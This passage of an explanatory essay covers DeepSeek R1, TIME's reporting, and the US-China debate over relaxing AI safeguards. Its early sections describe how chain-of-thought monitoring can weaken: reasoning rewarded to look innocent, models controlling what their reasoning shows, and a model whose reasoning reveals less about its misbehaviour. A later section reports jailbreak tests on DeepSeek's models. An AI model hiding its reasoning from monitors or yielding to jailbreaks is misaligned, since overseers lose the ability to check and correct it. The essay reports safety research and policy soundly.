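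R1's training gives some grounds for suspicion. DeepSeek wanted the chain of thought to sound natural, and it admitted in *DeepSeek-R1* that this style might lead users to trust the model more than they should. In the last stage of training, the harmlessness reward applied to both the chain of thought and the answer. A model could respond by writing more innocent-looking reasoning without changing what it does. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists pressure from monitors among the threats to readable reasoning.

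Still, a safety team needs the reasoning only to contain a clue when something is wrong, not to give a complete and honest account of every decision. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that reading the chain of thought can be far more effective than watching only a model's actions and outputs.

There is also a technical reason to expect clues in a model's written reasoning. A language model does a limited amount of computation for each token, but it can solve longer problems by writing down intermediate steps and reading them back. If a task is hard enough that the model has to write down its steps, a monitor can read them. This protection weakens as models become able to do more without writing anything down.

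### Has the worry come true?

Six months after Perrigo's article, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations jointly published *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), which called readable reasoning a "fragile opportunity" for AI safety.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests leading models before their release. It measures their monitorability, which its *Technical primer* (2026) defines as how well people can tell what a system is doing from its actions, outputs and other evidence. AISI concluded in a post, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026), that several of the properties that make this possible are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) wrote in the technical report behind the post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some were weakening faster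 than they had expected.

Without writing down any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, according to a summary by the Chinese news site ifeng (2026). The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. The blog post *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI as reporting that, in its own tests, Astra's chain of thought contained less incriminating information about its misbehaviour than those of earlier models.

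AISI also found that recent models are better at controlling what their written reasoning shows when a researcher tells them to. OpenAI had earlier found models surprisingly bad at this, which it took as good news. The two results are compatible if newer models have improved. The models AISI tested still struggled to keep up this control over very long stretches of reasoning, and the tests don't show how often models do this without instructions.

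So Perrigo was right that reasoning would become harder to check, but the main cause may not be the one he described. Astra could solve those problems without a private language because it could do more of the work before writing anything. That ability may come from better pretraining rather than from how developers reward the reasoning. If so, a developer could reward readable language, as DeepSeek did with R1, and still lose much of the benefit as its base models improved.

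*Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* links badly designed rewards to reasoning that is harder to monitor. It also describes reasoning in internal numbers, the method used in Coconut, as a continuing concern.

The models themselves are not necessarily becoming more dangerous. Mills (2026), in *AI models are becoming unknowable*, wrote that they may be getting safer and harder to monitor at the same time. That is possible, but it would be harder to confirm. AISI still considers monitoring useful and says other methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning. Perrigo made much the same point about those methods in January 2025.

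## Is competition with China a reason to relax AI safeguards?

Keeping a model's reasoning readable may mean giving up a little performance, which a developer is less likely to accept if it fears losing to a rival. Within days of R1's release, people in Washington applied the same logic to whole countries. Donald Trump, who had just returned to the presidency, said DeepSeek should leave American industry "laser-focused on competing to win". David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, connected R1 to regulation, posting that it showed how competitive the AI race would be and that "President Trump was right to rescind the Biden EO", as Andrew Chow reported in TIME's article on DeepSeek and national security.

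Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 required, among other things, that developers of the most powerful models give the government their safety test results. Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day in office and the day DeepSeek released R1, so R1 can hardly have been the reason. Sacks was using R1 to justify a decision Trump had already made.

### How the argument works

In full, the argument goes roughly like this:

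1. The country that leads in AI will gain a decisive advantage over its rivals.
2. Safeguards slow developers down.
3. Chinese developers will not slow down, whatever the United States does.
4. Safeguards on American developers would therefore help China win, so the United States should not impose them.

The first step was popular in Washington well before DeepSeek. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces it to the period after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Some of Biden's officials came to believe that human-level AI was close, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever built it first would keep the lead for good. They tried to slow China by restricting its access to chips. But the administration also imposed reporting requirements on American developers, so it evidently didn't think the first step led to the fourth.

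Not everyone who found R1 alarming wanted fewer rules. In *A Cold War Model for AI*, a March 2025 opinion piece for TIME, Hendrycks and Schmidt (2025) called R1 "a dangerous inflection point" in the race. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, and Eric Schmidt is the former Google chief whom Booth had quoted in January. They compared AI to the atomic bomb, on which America's monopoly lasted only four years, and took Cold War deterrence as their model.

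Someone can value safeguards and still argue that competition with China is a reason to relax them. The best Chinese models are only months behind the American ones, so American developers could lose the lead if a rule delayed them by six months. The new leader might be less careful. Chow noted that nobody outside DeepSeek seemed to know what kind of safety team it had. American safeguards could then make the world less safe.

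The Institute for Law & AI drew the opposite conclusion from a narrow gap, arguing that if the two countries are level, they should "race less rather than more". To illustrate the disagreement with invented numbers, suppose a country values finishing first at 100 and a catastrophe at 0. Dropping its safeguards would raise its chance of finishing first from 50% to 60%, but also the chance of catastrophe from 5% to 15%.

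| Choice | Expected value if finishing second is worth 40 | Expected value if finishing second is worth 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep safeguards | 66.5 | 47.5 |
| Drop safeguards, rival keeps its own | 64.6 | 51.0 |
| Drop safeguards, rival does the same | 59.5 | 42.5 |

In the last row, the rival has also dropped its safeguards, so the chance of finishing first returns to 50% but the extra risk remains. Dropping safeguards is worthwhile only if finishing second is about as bad as a catastrophe and the rival doesn't respond. People who accept the competition argument usually think finishing second would be terrible, but they have said much less about how China would respond.

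The second step, that safeguards slow developers down, depends heavily on the safeguard. Sending test results to the government takes some staff time, whereas a ban on training above a certain size could delay a company's plans by years. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, wrote that Beijing had introduced "the world's most extensive and detailed regulations on AI" over four years without dramatically slowing innovation. Developers there must register and test their models. DeepSeek built R1 while many of these rules were in force, so its success is a poor reason for the United States to give up much lighter ones. But China's early rules were mainly about controlling information online, so they are weak evidence of how much rules on dangerous capabilities would slow developers.

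### Was the DeepSeek app a security threat?

Chow's article was mostly about a more immediate danger, the app that millions of Americans had just installed. According to DeepSeek's privacy policy, the company collected users' IP addresses and keystroke patterns, might train its models on what they typed, and stored their personal information on servers in China. Douglas Schmidt, a dean at William & Mary, thought the risk could amount to "TikTok on steroids", because people tell a chatbot far more about themselves than a video app can learn. The US Navy banned its members from using DeepSeek, and the White House said the National Security Council was looking into it.

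In a statement that Elliott quoted, John Moolenaar, the Republican who leads the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, described DeepSeek as "controlled by the Chinese Communist Party" and accused it of erasing the party's history of atrocities. His committee called for stronger export controls on the technology behind DeepSeek. Users could easily confirm the censorship, since R1 refused to discuss the Tiananmen massacre and treated Taiwan as part of China. There was less support for the claim that the party controlled DeepSeek. Liang Wenfeng met Xi Jinping in the weeks after R1's release, but many Chinese executives meet Xi without taking orders on their models.

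None of Chow's sources pointed to a case in which the Chinese government had obtained data from DeepSeek's users. They described what the government could do, and that possibility is enough reason for a navy to be careful. The danger also came much more from the app than from the model. Anyone who downloads R1's parameters and runs them on a private computer sends no data to Hangzhou. The model may still refuse questions about Tiananmen, because training can build such refusals into the parameters.

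Calli Schroeder of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American advocacy group, agreed that the concerns were valid but told Chow that "all of those are present in U.S. AI products, too". Ben Winters of the Consumer Federation of America thought American companies were abusing people's data in similar ways, and that "just because they're doing it in America doesn't make it better". Winters goes a little too far. Schroeder acknowledged that a government can more easily access servers on its own territory, and it matters a great deal to a naval officer which government that is.

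Winters also expected American companies to use DeepSeek as a new excuse to say that "we really cannot be regulated right now", and this point holds up better. But a law limiting what chatbot companies may collect and keep would protect Americans from both DeepSeek and its American competitors. Removing rules from the American companies would do nothing about data in China. The fears about the app are a reason for at least one kind of safeguard and don't support Sacks's conclusion.

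Elliott was less interested in whether DeepSeek's app was dangerous than in who would decide. Congress had passed a law to force TikTok's sale or removal, and the Supreme Court had upheld it that month, yet Trump had given TikTok a 75-day reprieve. Elliott expected DeepSeek's future to depend on Trump's mood in the same way. This was reasonable, since Trump had called DeepSeek both a wake-up call and a "positive" development on the same day, but it was a columnist's prediction, not a report of a White House decision.

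### Does China neglect AI safety?

The third step of the argument is often put more bluntly: China doesn't care about safety, so the United States can't afford to. In August 2025 TIME published an opinion piece against this view by Brian Tse, who runs Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety. Tse (2025), in *China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S.*, gave these examples:

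- Ding Xuexiang, a vice-premier, said at Davos that a driver can't accelerate with confidence if the brakes aren't under control.
- Xi chaired a Politburo study session on AI in April 2025 and warned of "unprecedented" risks.
- The national emergency plan lists AI safety alongside pandemics and cyberattacks.
- Regulators require safety assessments before companies release generative AI, and had recently removed more than 3,500 products that broke the rules.
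- China issued more national AI standards in the first half of 2025 than in the previous three years.
- Chinese researchers' output of technical papers on the safety of the most advanced AI more than doubled in a year.

The regulators' work is the strongest evidence on the list, because it imposed costs on companies. But the China Media Project (2025), which studies Chinese media and politics, argued that the state's idea of AI safety is in important respects "fundamentally unsafe by the standards of freer societies", because it includes the party's political goals. A chatbot that discusses Tiananmen freely would be unsafe by the state's definition. The system that Tse cited as a sign of responsibility therefore probably produced some of the censorship that alarmed Moolenaar.

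For catastrophic risks, such as a model that helps someone make a pathogen, the record in 2025 was thinner. That February, China launched a counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) found that its main job was to represent China abroad, and that it did not seem set up to test models itself. They thought the government backed it mostly to gain a place in international discussions, and that economic growth was the government's higher priority. Some of the body's member institutions do run tests, including on whether a model could advise users on dangerous chemicals, though the quality of this work is sometimes unclear. Concordia's newsletter, *AI Safety in China #19*, also raised questions about the body's mandate at home and its ability to test models.

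By early 2025, 17 Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, had also endorsed a set of AI Safety Commitments, which Scott Singer saw as part of "a surprising consensus" between leading developers in both countries. But DeepSeek's models were still easy to misuse. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published tests using a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request to get around a model's refusals. DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which also promotes American AI, but bias would not easily explain such a large difference.

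China's attitude also changes with its circumstances. Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment (2025) divided its AI policy since 2017 into a period of light regulation and heavy investment, a crackdown from 2020, and a loosening from late 2022 as Beijing tried to catch up and revive growth. They wrote that after DeepSeek's success, China had more confidence in its technology but a weaker economy, which made its next move unusually hard to predict.

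Tse was right that China regulates AI, and on paper it does so far more than the United States. His evidence doesn't show that Beijing would hold back a powerful model because of a catastrophic risk. But the case for American safeguards doesn't depend on that, because Chinese developers also work under rules, and those rules did not stop them from competing.

### From the repeal to the Action Plan

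On 23 January 2025, before the shares fell, Trump signed an order to remove barriers to American AI leadership and asked for a plan. The White House published it exactly six months later. The plan's opening lines, which Asia Times quoted, match the first step of the argument almost word for word: the United States is in a race for "global dominance" in AI, and "whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards".

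The day before, *Inside Trump's Long-Awaited AI Strategy* (Perrigo, 2025) had previewed the plan in TIME's AI newsletter. A person who knew the plan's contents told Perrigo it was "mostly carrots, not sticks". It would ease permits for data centres, cut red tape and discourage states from regulating AI. It would also promote American models abroad, because officials worried that countries which relied on DeepSeek and other Chinese models would give Beijing leverage over them. DeepSeek's influence is easiest to see in this promotion abroad and in the plan's support for American open-weight models, since the deregulation was coming anyway.

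*Trump Unveils Plan to Win AI 'Race' by Stripping Away Regulations* (Lee, 2025), TIME's news story on the launch, put the word "race" in quotation marks. Trump treated the race as real, promising in his speech that America would win and would not leave its innovators "strangled with red tape".

The administration kept some safeguards. Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* describes how the administration gave less priority to bias, privacy and misinformation because they had little bearing on who would win the race. Officials still gave some attention to cybersecurity and alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, because failures there could damage national security.

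In 2026, after AI agents had broken into computer networks, Trump signed an order asking companies to give the government oversight of new models before their public release. Sheehan published a commentary arguing that the order would not hold back American competition with China. It was similar in spirit to the Biden policy Trump had repealed, but compliance was voluntary rather than required. China had not fallen far behind in the meantime, so the argument from competition was as strong or weak as it had been in January 2025, but Washington's view of the danger had changed. Business Report's *The US and China diverge on how best to manage AI's growing risks*, a summary of New York Times reporting, describes growing American anxiety and a Chinese view of AI as a manageable technology whose benefits outweigh its risks.

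### From Bletchley to Shenzhen

Long before R1, TIME had asked whether the two countries could cooperate on safety. In November 2023, China and the United States both signed the Bletchley Declaration, a statement on AI risks issued at the first AI Safety Summit, in Britain. For *Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant*, Henshall and Gordon (2023) interviewed researchers who disagreed about how much this meant. Robert Trager of Oxford University pointed out that Washington and Moscow had agreed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons in 1968, while they were bitter rivals. Bill Drexel of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, thought even narrow cooperation would be difficult, because American diplomats found that China repeatedly put its wider contest with the United States ahead of shared problems. In his speech at the summit, China's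 vice-minister alluded to the chip restrictions.

Drexel also suggested that Beijing might favour strict international rules if it thought it couldn't keep up, since the rules would slow the Americans. That was plausible in 2023, when Baidu's chatbot was sometimes worse than ChatGPT even in Chinese. Three years later, Chinese models were only months behind and Xi was still calling for cooperation, so weakness can't be the whole explanation, though China remained far behind in chips.

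Officials from the two governments met to discuss AI risks in May 2024, then held no more such talks for two years. When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, trade dominated and the leaders reached no agreement on AI's future, according to TIME's *How A.I. Was the Elephant in the Room at the Trump-Xi Summit* (2026). Yingyi Ma, a China scholar at Syracuse University, told TIME that "an opening chapter of an A.I. cold war is emerging" (quoted in the Maxwell School's *Yingyi Ma Cited in TIME Article on the Trump-Xi Summit and AI*, 2026). But the visit led the two governments to agree afterwards to set up a dialogue on AI, as Sheehan noted in July.

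Sheehan didn't expect the talks to produce binding agreements. He proposed that each country make its own systems safer for its own reasons while sharing some methods, such as tests for whether a model can discover new pathogens or evade human control. He admitted that this carries a risk, because learning to test for a capability can help someone build it. His rule was to share techniques that add much more safety than capability, such as one that makes a model 25% safer and 2% more capable. The talks would also give each side some idea of what the other was doing. Without that, Sheehan argued, leaders in each country will assume the other has given up on safety to win, which is the assumption behind the third step.

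In September, Sheehan and Julian Gewirtz took a similar position in TIME's opinion pages. In *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous*, Gewirtz and Sheehan (2026) wrote that the two countries were not ready to slow down but had plenty to discuss.

Events that month largely supported this. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the governments held their first AI dialogue while Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails. At their Washington summit days later, Trump and Xi agreed on a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue", to meet by November, and a channel for reporting AI incidents (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

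At a meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump opposed global rules on AI and Xi urged the US and China to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions made with AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

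A sceptical article for the Council on Foreign Relations argued that China sees these meetings as a way to get American technology, and that Washington should discuss only safety while tightening export controls as far as it can. Sheehan agreed that the United States should walk away if China tried to trade safety promises for chips. Neither government has agreed to build anything more slowly, so the third step of the argument is still true in its narrow form. The talks matter more for safeguards that cause little delay, which a country can adopt without waiting for its rival.

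### Whose views did TIME carry?

The people TIME quoted could affect how convincing readers found all this. These are the main ones in the four January 2025 articles by Perrigo and Chow:

| Type of institution | People quoted |
|---|---|
| AI companies | Amodei and Bowman (Anthropic), Wang (Scale AI), Liang (DeepSeek, in remarks from 2024) |
| Finance | Andreessen, a strategist at Pictet |
| Think tanks and policy research | Heim (RAND), Singer (Carnegie), Stephenson (Federation of American Scientists), Brundage |
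| Consultancy close to the US government | Harris (Gladstone AI) |
| US government | Trump, Sacks, the White House press secretary |
| Advocacy groups and other nonprofits | Schroeder, Winters, Ross Burley (Centre for Information Resilience) |
| Universities | Schmidt (William & Mary) |

No Chinese researcher is among the people interviewed for a story about a Chinese company and, in part, about what China would do next. Tse's article partly corrected this, but it was an outside opinion piece published almost seven months later.

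Almost all the critics of deregulation appeared in Chow's article, so someone who read only Perrigo's first explainer would have read about the race but seen little of the critics' response. Chow gave both sides, but he also described DeepSeek in his own words as "a major inflection point in the AI arms race", treating as settled in a news report something his sources were arguing about. The fullest cases for deterrence, for safeguards and for dialogue all appeared in opinion pieces by outside writers, and TIME's reporters did not endorse them.

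There is no good evidence that this coverage influenced policy. Trump revoked Biden's order before TIME published its first explainer on DeepSeek, and the race argument had been circulating among American officials for about two years. Some of the opinion writers may also have had influence apart from TIME. Gewirtz, for instance, worked on China policy in Biden's National Security Council. Even if a later policy closely matched what one of them wrote in TIME, it would be hard to credit the magazine.
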